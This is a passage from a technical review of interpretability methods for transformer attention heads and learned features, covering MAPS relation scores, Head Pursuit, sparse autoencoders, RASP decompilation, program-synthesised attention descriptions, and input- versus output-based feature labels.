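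A more suitable control would be the identity matrix, which leaves every embedding unchanged. If a relation already scores well without a head, a head's score on it means little. Antonyms need this control more than most relations because words like "hot" and "cold" occur in similar contexts. The synonym scores are somewhat reassuring, since a head that simply promoted similar words should also do well on synonyms, but the best synonym score in Pythia 6.9B is 0.36, well below the 0.64 for antonyms.

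The concern also affects how to interpret heads that pass the test for several relations. In GPT-2 xl, 38% of the labelled heads have relations from more than one of the four categories, compared with 11% in Llama-3.1 70B. Many of the documented name-copying heads in GPT-2 medium also pass for capitals, languages and "year to following year". These heads could have several separate functions, or one loose function that overlaps with several lists.

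### Name copiers that no study had listed

Elhelo and Geva compared their labels with documented heads in two models. In GPT-2 small, MAPS found all three name movers and both negative name movers. In GPT-2 medium, it found the heads that Merullo and colleagues had described as copying names or producing capitals. Elhelo and Geva left five heads out of this comparison because they found no explanation of why the earlier study had labelled them as movers.

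The result for GPT-2 small is less independent than it looks, because the MAPS score for name copying is nearly the same measurement, with a stricter cut-off, as the copy score that Wang and colleagues used to support the name-mover role. The capital heads are a better test, because Merullo and colleagues found them while tracing how the model answers questions about capitals.

MAPS also labelled 25 heads in GPT-2 small and 46 in GPT-2 medium that the earlier studies had not recognised. The 46 consist of 31 name copiers and 15 capital heads. For GPT-2 small, an appendix reports 21 additional name copiers, six of which are backup name movers in Wang and colleagues' circuit, but does not itemise the rest of the 25.

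The name copiers outside the circuit could be discoveries or false positives. Elhelo and Geva tested them by forcing their attention onto a name. The relation scores correlated with the actual copying at 0.94, so the label describes the OV circuits correctly. The test doesn't show whether these heads ever attend to names without being forced to.

How often head 8.11 promotes a name depends heavily on the prompt. Its relation score for name copying is 0.88, but with its attention unmodified, it promotes the name only 23% of the time when the prompt is "This is a document about" followed by a name. It does so 92% of the time when the prompt gives two examples of repeating a name and then a third name to repeat. So the head does copy names in the right context, though a prompt designed to elicit copying is an easy case.

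One could test a given head by finding passages of ordinary text where it attends strongly to a name, then removing the head on those passages and checking whether the model gets worse at predicting the name. If it does, the head is a real name copier that the original task didn't involve. If the head never attends to names outside specially written prompts, it can copy names, but the model may not use that ability. If it copies nearly every word it attends to, "name copier" is accurate but too narrow. The six backup heads show that an unlisted copier can be real and still contribute little to a particular task while the main name movers are intact.

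### What token pairs leave out

MAPS can only describe operations that turn one token into another. Elhelo and Geva say it would miss idioms and positional features. This limitation affects 13 of the 26 heads in the name-sentence circuit. The other 13 are name movers, negative name movers and backups, which promote or suppress names, so token pairs suit them. MAPS found 11 of these and missed two backups.

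The other 13 are the previous-token, duplicate-token, induction and S-inhibition heads. In the name sentences, these heads pass on information such as "this name is a repeat" or "avoid the name in that place", which a pair of tokens can't express. $M$ would show that an induction head can copy a word, but it wouldn't distinguish that head from other copying heads, because induction heads are defined by where they attend.

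Early layers are a related problem. Their output mostly serves later layers, so it needn't resemble the unembedding directions of any tokens. This became clear when Elhelo and Geva tried a version of MAPS without a fixed list. For each head, they found the 30 tokens whose embeddings the OV matrix lengthens most, using the ratio

$$\sigma_t = \frac{\lVert e_t W_{VO}\rVert}{\lVert e_t\rVert}$$

and collected the five tokens that the head promotes most for each. GPT-4o then described any pattern it saw. One head in Pythia 6.9B turns "week" into "month" and "month" into "year", so it extends periods of time. Another turns "retinal" into "eye" and "ACL" into "knee".

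GPT-4o described a pattern for 62% of the heads in Pythia 6.9B and GPT-2 xl. The share was between 60% and 96% in the middle and upper layers, but 20% to 60% in the early and last layers. Five graduate students checked 272 heads, and in 80% of cases they agreed with GPT-4o about whether there was a pattern. Most of the disagreements were over heads where GPT-4o had described a pattern that the students couldn't see. These made up about 17% of the heads checked, so the true share of heads with a visible pattern is probably closer to half. The students compared the descriptions with lists of tokens from the weights, not with what the heads do in text.

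### The unembedding as a dictionary

Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025), in *Head Pursuit*, describe only the output side, but use a head's actual outputs on real prompts. They treat each token's direction in the unembedding as an entry in a dictionary, and look for a short list of entries that together reconstruct what the head writes. The algorithm, simultaneous orthogonal matching pursuit, comes from signal processing:

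1. Collect the head's output on each of many prompts, averaged over the tokens of the prompt. At the start, all of it counts as unexplained.
2. For every token in the vocabulary, take the dot product of its direction with each unexplained output. Ignore the signs, add up the results over all prompts, and select the token with the largest total.
3. Find the weighted combination of all tokens selected so far that comes closest to the original outputs.
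4. Subtract this combination from the outputs. Whatever remains is the new unexplained part. Go back to step 2 until the list has the desired length.

The subtraction stops near-duplicates from filling the list. Take a head with the outputs (4, 0) and (4, 1) on two prompts, and three invented token directions in two dimensions:

| Token | Direction | Total in round 1 | Total in round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
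| October | (1, 0) | 8.00 | 0 |
| Oct | (0.96, 0.28) | 7.96 | 0.28 |
| July | (0, 1) | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The algorithm selects "October" first. A plain ranking would put "Oct" second, although it adds almost nothing new. Subtracting four times "October" from both outputs leaves only (0, 0) and (0, 1), so the algorithm selects "July" second.

The logit lens, an older technique, gives roughly a plain ranking. It multiplies an activation by the unembedding and lists the tokens that score highest. For one head in Mistral-7B, it lists "vaccine", "Covid", "pandemic", "COVID" and "Soviet", so most people would probably have called this a pandemic head. For the same head, Basile and colleagues get "COVID", "Soviet", "Obama", "Biden" and "Clinton", which they label "Politics".

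To search for a particular concept, they restrict the dictionary to a list of words, such as the names of countries, and rank the heads by how much of the variation in each head's output these words can explain. The method then uses a closed vocabulary and gives one score per head and concept.

They tested the rankings by reversing the sign of the selected heads' outputs. In Mistral-7B, reversing the 8 highest-ranked heads for countries, or 0.8% of the total, noticeably reduced performance on trivia questions whose answer is a country. Performance on other questions fell less, and reversing random heads from the same layers made no significant difference. Reversing heads chosen with the logit lens reduced performance equally on both kinds of question.

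The effects on image captions are larger. In LLaVA-NeXT-7B, a model that takes images as well as text, reversing 8 heads selected for colours left 27% of the colour words in its captions, while a score for overall caption quality fell by only 4%. When Basile and colleagues instead multiplied the outputs of the same heads by five, the number of colour words rose by 53%. For number words, reversing 8 heads left 84% of them, and reversing 16 left 10%.

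These results show that the method can find heads with a specific influence on the output, but they are weaker evidence that the model depends on those heads. Ablation removes a head's contribution, whereas reversing the sign makes the head push the other way. The algorithm selects heads whose outputs lie along the directions of colour words, so reversing them pushes directly against those words. This would reduce colour naming somewhat even if the model had other ways of naming colours.

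The choice of words also affects which heads the algorithm selects. In another model, Gemma3-12B, a list of words about feelings made it select heads that specialise in producing individual letters, apparently because the tokenizer had split some of the words into pieces. Basile and colleagues had to restrict the list to single-token words. They acknowledge that an incomplete or noisy list can bias the selection.

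The main experiments don't test the method on heads with documented roles. It should find name movers, since they write names, but like token pairs, it misses signals that aren't tokens. It also leaves out the head's input, so it could give the label "names of capitals" both to a head that turns "France" into "Paris" and to one that copies "Paris" from earlier in the text. MAPS would distinguish the two.

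### Learned features of attention output

Sparse autoencoders can find directions that don't correspond to any token. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues trained one for each attention layer of GPT-2 small rather than one for each head, because several heads may write one feature together. They trained each autoencoder on the outputs of its layer's 12 heads, taken just before the final matrix combines them and joined into one long vector.

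Each learned feature is then a direction with 12 sections, one per head. If $d_{i,k}$ is the section of feature $i$ that belongs to head $k$, the head's share of the feature is

$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert d_{i,k}\rVert}{\sum_{j=1}^{12}\lVert d_{i,j}\rVert}$$

If all 12 heads write a feature equally, each head's share is 0.08. If one head's section has length 0.9 and the other 11 sections each have length 0.1, that head's share is 0.45. For each of the 144 heads, the researchers took the ten features with the largest shares, read the texts that activated them, and looked for a common theme.

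Features in the first four layers mostly concern single tokens and pairs of words. They become more abstract up to about layer 9, where one head has features for things people do to eyes. All ten features seemed related in 14 heads, including head 8.1, which appears to copy prepositions. The estimate that about 90% of the heads have several roles is based on the other heads, where at least some of the features didn't fit the rest.

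The person who labelled the heads mostly did not know in advance which ones earlier studies had described. Kissane and colleagues report that the labels are consistent with known induction, previous-token, successor and duplicate-token heads. Eleven of the 26 heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit appear in their table of notable heads, which allows a more detailed comparison:

| Head | Role in the name-sentence circuit | Label from learned features |
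|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Duplicate-token | Variants of "of" |
| 3.0 | Duplicate-token | Duplicate-token |
| 4.11 | Previous-token | Previous-token |
| 5.5 | Induction | Induction |
| 6.9 | Induction | Induction |
| 7.9 | S-inhibition | Phrases of reasoning and justification |
| 9.9 | Name mover | Copying, usually names, with some induction |
| 9.0 | Backup name mover | Specific concepts, such as actions involving eyes |
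| 10.1 | Backup name mover | Physical or spatial properties |
| 10.6 | Backup name mover | Official titles |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | Capital-letter completions |

Five of the 11 labels agree with the documented role. Like 7.9, the four backup heads could easily do something on ordinary text other than their role in the name sentences. Head 0.1 is a clearer miss, since it behaves as a duplicate-token head on random tokens too, but the method lists a different head in that layer, 0.5, as the duplicate-token head. Kissane and colleagues warn that ten features may show only a head's most prominent role.

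However, learned features did help explain how the induction heads represent the position of the first "John", a question Wang and colleagues had left open. Kissane and colleagues removed the features of layer 5 one at a time and found three that clearly mattered. All three respond to a repeated word, and their response depends on whether the word's earlier occurrence came before or after "and".

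This suggested that the model tracks names by their side of the "and", not by counting positions. To test this without using the features, the researchers changed all the names in a sentence and added text at the beginning and between the two occurrences of the repeated name. They kept only the order of the names around "and". When they inserted the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6 from these altered sentences, 93% of the logit difference remained, relative to setting those outputs to zero. When they changed only "and" to "alongside", 43.6% remained.

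Neither token pairs nor single output tokens could have expressed "a repeat of the name after 'and'". The features also show that the name "S-inhibition" fits only some sentences. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the signal lowers attention to the name after "and", which is the repeated name, John. If the sentence begins "When John and Mary", the signal raises attention to the name after "and", which is now Mary, the right answer. The researchers traced this through one S-inhibition head and one name mover, where eight pairs of features explained 62% of the variation in attention scores.

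Heads 5.1 and 5.5, both in layer 5, look like induction heads. The features of head 5.1 suggested that it needs at least two matching tokens before it copies the next one. On repeated random tokens, its induction score rose from below 0.3 with one matching token to above 0.7 with longer matches, while head 5.5 already scored 0.7 with one. In ordinary text, replacing a token so that only one matching token remained cut the score of head 5.1 from 0.55 to 0.05. Head 5.5 still scored 0.43 after the same change.

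This vocabulary's weakness is that it splits one operation into many entries. One succession feature means "16 came before, add 1", and other numbers presumably need their own features. In a small two-layer model, the researchers found hundreds of induction features that each predict one particular token, such as "board". Someone has to notice that these features all belong to one operation, which is easy to miss with ten features per head. MAPS does better here because it uses a list of 133 "year to following year" pairs to measure succession with a single number.

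The features are also incomplete. Replacing a layer's real output with a reconstruction from the features preserves between 76% and 99% of what the layer contributes to the model's predictions. The lowest value is for layer 8, which contains two of the four S-inhibition heads. Only 60% of 30 sampled features in that layer made sense to the researchers, compared with 97% in the first layer.

### Units smaller than a head

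Singular vectors offer a way to split up a head's OV matrix without training anything. Any matrix is a sum of simple parts,

$$W_{VO} = \sum_r \sigma_r\, u_r^\top v_r$$

where each part reads one direction $u_r$ and writes another direction $v_r$ with strength $\sigma_r$. One can multiply $v_r$ by the unembedding and read off a list of tokens. Millidge and Black did this in 2022 for attention heads and MLP layers, and had a language model interpret the lists. Elhelo and Geva object that this does not consider which inputs the head maps to which outputs.

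Copying heads would also cause trouble. An ideal copying head passes on every direction it handles with equal strength, so all its $\sigma_r$ are the same. The singular vectors are then not unique, because any rotation of them describes the matrix equally well. The lists for such a head could be arbitrary mixtures of names, even though its function is very simple.

He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, instead train a replacement for a whole attention layer, made of thousands of tiny heads. Each tiny head has its own output direction $w_o$ and computes a single number at each position,

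$$z_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\,(w_v \cdot x_j)$$

which says how much of that direction to write. Here $w_v$ is the one direction that the tiny head reads. In Pythia-160M, about 6,000 of them replace the 12 heads of each layer, and only 64 may be active at any position. They keep attention weights, which sparse autoencoders do not, so a description can include both where a tiny head looks and what it writes. Its QK circuit is as large as in a normal head, and groups of tiny heads share one.

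He and colleagues used path patching on suitable tasks to search the replacement layers for documented types of head, and found tiny heads that act as induction, name-mover, successor and copy-suppression heads. This is a looser check than recovering the documented roles of particular heads. With about 72,000 candidates in 12 layers, at least one was likely to increment numbers, and the search doesn't measure how many tiny heads would get a wrong label.

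About a quarter of the tiny heads combine work that the original model spreads over several heads. One that predicts "you" by induction draws almost equally on two induction heads in layer 5. A label for either original head would describe only part of this behaviour.

The tiny heads split operations as finely as learned features do. Separate tiny heads perform induction for the ending "ve", for last names and for abbreviations. In Llama-3.1 8B, three of them together carry the first number of "36+62=" to the end of the prompt. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and one to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 fits all three, so the three heads represent it jointly, and none of their individual labels mentions it.

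## Programs as descriptions of heads and MLP layers

A few lines of code can express the induction rule for every word, without a separate learned feature for each one. Code also makes a description exact. "Attends mostly to the previous token" doesn't specify how much attention goes elsewhere, or what happens at the first token, which has no previous one. A program has to give a number for every pair of tokens, so researchers can compare its output with the head's actual attention. They can also replace the head with the program and run the model.

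### A previous-token program and its score

Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, describe attention heads with Python functions that take a sentence and return a matrix of attention weights. A simple function for a previous-token head could look like this:

```python
def previous_token(tokens):
    n = len(tokens)
    A = np.zeros((n, n))
    A[0, 0] = 1              # the first token can only attend to itself
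    for i in range(1, n):
        A[i, i - 1] = 1      # every other token attends one back
    return A
```

They score a program by its overlap with the real weights. If $A$ is the head's attention matrix and $\hat A$ is the program's output,

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\min(A_{ij}, \hat A_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j}\max(A_{ij}, \hat A_{ij})}$$

Suppose a head has these invented weights:

| Attending from | The | old | dog | slept |
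|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 1 | – | – | – |
| old | 0.8 | 0.2 | – | – |
| dog | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | – |
| slept | 0.3 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The program puts a weight of 1 on the previous token in each row after the first. The smaller values sum to 1 + 0.8 + 0.7 + 0.6 = 3.1 and the larger ones to 4.9, so the overlap is 3.1/4.9 = 0.63.

Every row of both matrices sums to 1, so the two totals always add up to twice the number of tokens. The overlap is therefore $s/(2-s)$, where $s$ is the average share of attention that the program places correctly. Here $s$ is 3.1/4, or 0.775. This is also the head's previous-token score if the first row is counted, so the program measures only what a routing primitive would.

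Code has the advantage of being editable. Editing the program to put 0.2 of the attention on the first token of the sentence and 0.8 on the previous token raises the overlap to 3.5/4.5 = 0.78. The formula also makes published scores easier to interpret. For example, an overlap of 0.70 means that a program places about 82% of the attention correctly.

### How a language model writes the programs

Hayes and colleagues generate programs for each head in several steps:

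1. They run the model on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and record the head's attention matrices.
2. They keep the largest 2.5% of the weights and list them as pairs of tokens in a prompt of about 4,000 tokens.
3. They ask a second language model, mainly Claude Sonnet 4, for a Python function that predicts the head's attention on new sentences. The function can call standard software for analysing grammar, and the prompt suggests looking for positional, syntactic and mixed patterns.
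4. They score the function, show the language model the sentences where it did best and worst, and ask for one revision.
5. They keep whichever version does better on held-out sentences.
6. They score every head against the programs written for other heads too, and assign it the one with the highest overlap.

The whole process cost about $150 and covered BERT, GPT-2 small, TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-3.2-3B. In their abstract, Hayes and colleagues say the library has fewer than 1,000 programs, but in their description of the method they say it has 1,664, one for each head in the four models. The smaller number would make sense if they had written none for Llama-3.2-3B, because the other three models have 992 heads in total.

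The final step, switching each head to the best program in the library, raises the mean overlap from 0.46 to 0.61 in GPT-2 and from 0.28 to 0.67 in TinyLlama. For 95.8% of the heads in GPT-2 and 99.9% of those in TinyLlama, a program written for some other head fits better than the head's own. The library therefore works as a closed vocabulary whose entries are programs written by a language model.

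### Which heads the programs fit

The median overlap on TinyStories is as high as 70%. Hayes and colleagues report that the fit improves with model size, with means of 69% for GPT-2, 74% for TinyLlama and 79% for Llama. But their appendix gives lower figures for the first two, 61% and 67%, and describes Llama's scores as moderate and GPT-2's as better, so the trend with size is uncertain. BERT clearly has the worst fit. Its heads can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones, which Hayes and colleagues think makes the heads' patterns harder to capture in code.

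The language model sorted the programs in the library into six categories to show which kinds fit. In GPT-2, programs that attend mainly to the first token dominate the early layers, and syntactic programs are more common in the middle layers. The early layers are harder to fit than the later ones, so some of the first-token programs there may be loose approximations. TinyLlama has a similar distribution, and a few recurring programs account for most of the Llama model. The few BERT heads with a good fit tend to match positional and linguistic programs.

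Hayes and colleagues do not report which programs the documented GPT-2 heads received, but they print part of the prompt for head 0.1, which Wang and colleagues identified as a duplicate-token head. The example sentence, '"He followed me everywhere!" Lily said with a smile', repeats no word, and every token attends almost entirely to itself. This is expected of a head that attends to copies of the current token, since the only copy here is the token itself.

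A language model that saw only such sentences would reasonably write "attend to the current token". That program would score very well on them and miss the documented role, which appears only when a word repeats. (The prompt includes other sentences, some of which may contain repeats.)

The same problem affects any head with a rare behaviour. If a head attends to the first token from 19 positions out of 20 and does something else at the remaining one, a first-token program has an overlap of 0.95/1.05, or 0.90. Hayes and colleagues acknowledge that their first-token category may hide important differences such as this.

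### Putting the programs into the model

Overlap gives equal weight to every row of a matrix, whether or not the model depends on that row. Hayes and colleagues therefore also replaced the attention weights of real heads with the programs' output, starting with the heads that the programs fit best. They measured perplexity, which rises as a model's predictions of text get worse. Replacing 25% of the heads raised perplexity by as little as 16%, so the typical probability of the correct next token fell by about 14%.

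A small increase in perplexity could also mean that the heads hardly mattered. Hayes and colleagues ran two controls, replacing the same heads in the same order. In one, each head received a random program from a different category, and perplexity rose by more than 1,000% within the first 5% to 10% of heads. In the other, they set the heads' outputs to zero, which did less damage than the wrong programs did, presumably because a head that reads from the wrong place adds misleading information to the stream.

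Zeroing is the more demanding comparison, because a program that does no better than zeroing the head has not captured anything the model needs. In GPT-2 and Llama, the programs did better than zeroing at every level tested. In TinyLlama, the two did equally well until about a quarter of the heads had been replaced. Hayes and colleagues think the best-fitting heads are mostly attention sinks, which put their attention on the first token and contribute almost nothing.

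The same caution applies to the question-answering results, which mostly show that the models can answer these questions without the replaced heads. Accuracy on six multiple-choice benchmarks held up when programs replaced 30% to 40% of the heads, and Hayes and colleagues conclude that the programs almost completely capture what those heads do. But deleting the heads gave nearly the same accuracy until about half were gone in GPT-2 and about a third in TinyLlama.

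These replacements test only half of each head, because the original OV circuit stays in place. A name mover and a negative name mover could share a program, and both replacements could work perfectly.

The programs also take only the text as input. In the passage about Zambia, a head attended to the word "a" because an earlier head had stored information about Zambia there. A Python function could in principle predict this, since everything in the stream comes from the text, but it would first have to repeat the earlier head's computation, and a program for a late head might need to reproduce much of the model.

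### Programs that pass results from one step to the next

RASP is a programming language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer, so one step can use what an earlier step wrote. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* describes how researchers compile RASP programs into transformers. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, go in the opposite direction and extract programs from small transformers trained in the usual way. Their version of the language has four main operations:

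| Operation | Part of the transformer | What it computes |
|---|---|---|
| Select | QK circuit | A score for each pair of positions, $v_q(i)^\top A\,v_k(j)$ |
| Aggregate | Attention-weighted sum | An average of a variable over earlier positions, weighted by the softmax of the scores |
| Element-wise operation | MLP layer | A function $f$ of the variables at one position |
| Project | Unembedding | A score for each possible next token, $A\,v$ |

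Here $v$ is a variable that holds a vector at each position. Every program starts with two variables, one for the token and one for its position, and each operation creates more. The translation folds a head's OV matrix into the matrices of the later steps that read its output, so the program accounts for what the head writes as well as where it attends.

The first translation reproduces the model exactly if a fixed linear operation can replace layer normalisation, which rescales the stream by an amount that depends on its contents. It can be very long, because it has separate lines for every route through the model. For a four-layer model that finds the most frequent letter in a string, it has 16,201,616 lines. Huang and colleagues then remove the parts that have little effect on the model's output. For this model, three lines remain, which count the letters, turn the counts into scores,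 and predict the letter with the highest score. The translation of a one-layer model trained on the same task starts with 56 lines and is reduced to an equivalent program.

They extracted another program from a two-layer model that copies a list of numbers with no repeats. Leaving out the handling of special markers, it is:

```text
s1 = select(q=pos, k=pos, op=(k == q-1))
a1 = aggregate(s=s1, v=token)
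s2 = select(q=token, k=a1, op=(k == q))
a2 = aggregate(s=s2, v=token)
logits = project(inp=a2, op=(inp == out))
```

The first two lines store the previous token at each position. The next two find the position whose stored token matches the current one, and copy the token at that position. Given "14 23 6 9" and a separator, the model first outputs 14. The position of 23 stores 14 as its previous token, so the model outputs 23 next.

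This is a previous-token head followed by an induction head. A text-only program could describe each head's attention, but here the variable `a1` also shows how the second head depends on the first. The program works on lists of any length the model can handle, whereas a circuit diagram usually connects particular positions in one template.

### Different primitives for attention and MLP layers

Attention and MLP layers need different primitives because a head compares positions and an MLP layer transforms the information at one position. The primitives for attention are standard choices of the matrix $A$. The identity matrix selects positions where two variables match, and shifting its diagonal by one selects the previous position. A matrix of zeros spreads attention evenly. Other matrices select every second or third position, give more weight to the first or last entries, or select a special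 marker.

The primitives for MLP layers are functions of a vector. For example, a head might pass on a mixture that is 0.6 "a", 0.3 "b" and 0.1 "c":

| Primitive | Formula | Result for (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| No-op | $f(x) = x$ | (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) |
| Sharpen, with $n = 2$ | $f(x)_i = x_i^n / \sum_j x_j^n$ | (0.78, 0.20, 0.02) |
| Harden | 1 for the largest entry, 0 for the rest | (1, 0, 0) |
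| Is-pure, with $\tau = 0.7$ | 1 for any entry above $\tau$, plus a final entry that is 1 if there is none | (0, 0, 0, 1) |

Another primitive combines several inputs into one variable with an entry for each combination, such as each possible sequence of three tokens.

Huang and colleagues test each MLP primitive $f$ by substitution. They record 20,000 inputs $x$ and outputs $v$ of the layer, then find the matrix $C$ that brings $C f(x)$ as close as possible to $v$. They run the model with $C f(x)$ in place of the layer's output and compute the match accuracy, which is the fraction of model inputs on which the model makes the same prediction as before at every scored position.

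They try the no-op first and accept it if the match accuracy is above 0.92. Otherwise they test all the primitives and choose the best, unless every one falls below 0.90. Because $C$ can be any matrix, an accepted no-op means that a linear function of the input can replace the layer, not that the layer does nothing. For attention and output matrices, they try the primitives in a fixed order and accept the first that keeps at least 95% of the pruned program's match accuracy.

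Most operations fail these tests. In the published programs, primitives replaced 34% of the select operations, 30% of the projections and 19% of the MLP operations. For the others, the researchers had to read the remaining matrices or study examples of the layer's inputs and outputs.

A model that sorts numbers shows how strict the test is. Its head collects the numbers larger than the current one and gives the smallest of these the most weight. The MLP layer then picks out the largest entry, which Huang and colleagues describe as hardening, but the harden primitive did not pass the test. A likely reason is that the layer has a second function. When no larger number remains, the head's attention is spread out, and this causes the layer to end the list. The label "hardens its input" is incomplete as a program, although it would have looked fine in a catalogue.

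The library also had no primitive that matched the MLP layer of a model that checks nested brackets up to four deep, even though the layer's rule is exact and easy to read. From examples, the researchers worked out that the layer compares the numbers of opening and closing brackets. It allows another opening bracket if the difference is less than four, a closing one if there are more opening brackets, and the end of the string if the numbers are equal.

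### Where decompilation works

Huang and colleagues trained models with up to four layers on inputs of at most 50 tokens and tested them on up to 150. They count a decompilation as successful if a program has a match accuracy of at least 90%.

| Tasks | Models handle longer inputs | Models do not |
|---|---|---|
| 11 algorithmic tasks | 8 tasks, all decompiled | 3 tasks, none decompiled |
| 17 formal languages | 14 languages, 9 decompiled | 3 languages, none decompiled |

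Decompilation works for algorithmic tasks such as sorting, counting, finding the majority, and copying lists without repeats. It fails for binary addition, copying strings with many repeats, and deciding whether the number of ones is even. Huang and colleagues argue that a model that fails on longer inputs probably has no short program. They also tried to decompile six models on short inputs only, where the models were almost perfect. This worked for three models but still failed for the other three, so a model can give correct answers even when this method can't extract a program from it.

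The link between whether a model can be decompiled and whether it handles longer inputs is also weaker when the same model is retrained from different random starting points. Ten models trained to copy strings with no repeated pair of tokens all handled longer inputs, but only seven could be decompiled. On a task with three interleaved majority votes, two of ten models were decompiled, although none handled longer inputs.

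Adding the primitives usually reduces accuracy only slightly, and the average match stays at 95%. But two of the published programs, though easier to read with the primitives, no longer meet the researchers' own 90% standard for a faithful description. One for the interleaved votes drops from 92% to 80%, and one for counting drops from 94% to 86%.

A program can also change during training while the model's behaviour stays almost the same. Earlier in training, a model that copied strings with no repeated pairs matched the last two tokens using attention alone. By the end, its first MLP layer combined three tokens into one variable, and the attention matched those combinations. Both versions copied well, so behavioural tests alone would not have distinguished them.

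Huang and colleagues have not applied the method to a language model. They think a whole language model is unlikely to reduce to a short program because its training text is so varied. But they think it may contain short programs for particular tasks, as induction heads suggest. Their current method also requires GPT-2's way of encoding positions, which most newer models have replaced.

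## Language-model neurons and learned features: describing inputs or outputs

No library of primitives exists yet for the MLP layers of a full-sized language model, so researchers mostly describe their neurons in free text. This practice began in 2023, when Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL based on texts that strongly activated them. To score a label, they had GPT-4 use only the label to predict the neuron's activations on a text, then compared the predictions with the real activations. Feldhus and Kopf report that only about 1,000 neurons scored at least 0.8 out of 1.

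Later researchers kept the basic procedure but mostly applied it to learned features, which are less often polysemantic. In Feldhus and Kopf's table of 16 studies, ten describe features from sparse autoencoders, four describe neurons and two describe attention heads. Labelling also became much cheaper. In 2024 EleutherAI, an open research group, estimated that labelling 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with an open model, compared with about $200,000 with earlier methods.

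Nearly all of these labels are input-based, because the labelling model sees only the texts that activate the component.

### What each kind of label is good for

Suppose a feature activates on dangerous requests, such as a request for help building a bomb, and makes the model more likely to refuse. This example comes from *Enhancing Automated Interpretability Pipelines with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, a blog post summarising a 2025 paper. Both "dangerous requests", an input-based label, and "refusal", an output-based one, describe the feature correctly.

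Someone building a detector needs a label that describes which inputs activate the feature, because a detector uses only the feature's activation, not its effect on the rest of the model. Input-based labels are also easy to check. One can run the model on ordinary text and see when the feature activates, without changing anything inside the model, and this works equally well in every layer.

Someone who wants to steer the model by raising or lowering the feature needs the label that describes its effect on the output. With only the label that describes its inputs, they might amplify the feature and expect the model to write dangerous requests. Causal explanations also need the output label, because a component can respond to a concept without affecting what the model does with it. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues,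 2025) cites two earlier results that support this concern. Jing Huang and colleagues (2023) found that neurons labelled by Bills and colleagues lacked causal influence on the concepts in their labels. Paulo and colleagues (2024) found that several input-based scores correlated negatively with a score based on intervening in the model.

In Gur-Arieh and colleagues' main example, a feature activates mostly on sentences about competition in business and finance, such as competitive bidding, but it promotes tokens that are forms of "war". Together, the inputs and outputs suggest that the feature promotes "war" in phrases like "bidding war", "trade war" and "culture war". If the feature were labelled "war" from its outputs and used to detect armed conflict, it would flag text about auctions. Someone who relied on the input label and amplified the feature to get more text about business competition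 might get text about war instead.

The two kinds of label are compatible, and for some features either would do. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared input-based and output-based descriptions by hand for 100 learned features of Gemma-2 2B, a small model from Google:

- In 41% of cases, the two descriptions were similar.
- In 23%, they covered different aspects that made sense together, as with "war".
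- In another 23%, the output-based description was a more general version of the input-based one.
- In 13%, they had no clear relation.

They considered only descriptions that had passed both of the study's automatic tests, so these proportions may not hold for features in general.

### MaxAct, VocabProj and TokenChange

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared three ways of collecting evidence about a feature. In all three, a second language model, GPT-4o mini, turns the evidence into a description.

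**MaxAct** is the usual input-based method. Researchers run the model on a large collection of text, record how strongly the feature activates, and show the labelling model the texts with the highest activations.

**VocabProj** applies the logit lens to the feature itself, so it uses only the model's weights. If $v_f$ is the direction that the feature writes to the residual stream and $W_U$ is the unembedding, the token scores are

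$$w = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(v_f)$$

Here LayerNorm is the model's final normalisation step and, for a neuron, $v_f$ is its output vector $w^{\mathrm{out}}_u$. The labelling model receives the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens.

**TokenChange** measures how amplifying the feature changes the model's output scores. Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran the model on 32 random passages of 32 tokens each, then ran it again with the feature held at a high value. They averaged the change in each vocabulary token's score, before conversion to a probability, over all positions. The labelling model receives the tokens with the highest and lowest average changes.

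VocabProj captures only the feature's direct contribution to the prediction. TokenChange also captures effects that pass through later layers, because the rest of the model runs after the change. To describe every MLP feature in Gemma-2 2B, MaxAct needs about 140 times as much computation as VocabProj and 390 times as much as TokenChange, even with a fairly small collection of text.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also combined the methods, either by giving the labelling model all the raw evidence at once or by joining the three finished descriptions.

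### Scores for activation and steering

The input test measures whether a description predicts what activates the feature. Another language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, reads the description and writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. Each sentence is scored by the feature's highest activation in it, and the description passes if the first five sentences have a higher average score than the other five.

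The output test measures whether a description fits the feature's effect. Gur-Arieh and colleagues gave the model three open-ended prompts, such as "I think", and amplified the feature to four levels, which produced 12 short texts. They did the same with two random features. GPT-4o mini then read the description and picked the matching set of texts from the three, so guessing would be right a third of the time.

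The table shows the percentage of descriptions that passed. All the features come from sparse autoencoders trained on either the residual stream or MLP layers.

| Features | Test | MaxAct | VocabProj | TokenChange | All three, raw evidence | All three, joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B, residual stream | Input | 56.6 | 50.1 | 44.7 | 66.6 | 57.7 |
| | Output | 49.2 | 56.5 | 54.9 | 64.9 | 66.9 |
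| Gemma-2 2B, MLP | Input | 50.4 | 20.9 | 22.3 | 55.7 | 31.6 |
| | Output | 35.1 | 37.2 | 40.3 | 48.7 | 49.9 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, MLP | Input | 56.4 | 20.2 | 25.4 | 62.7 | 39.1 |
| | Output | 49.6 | 48.2 | 53.1 | 51.6 | 55.5 |
| GPT-2 small, residual stream | Input | 44.4 | 23.7 | 25.4 | 60.4 | 42.4 |
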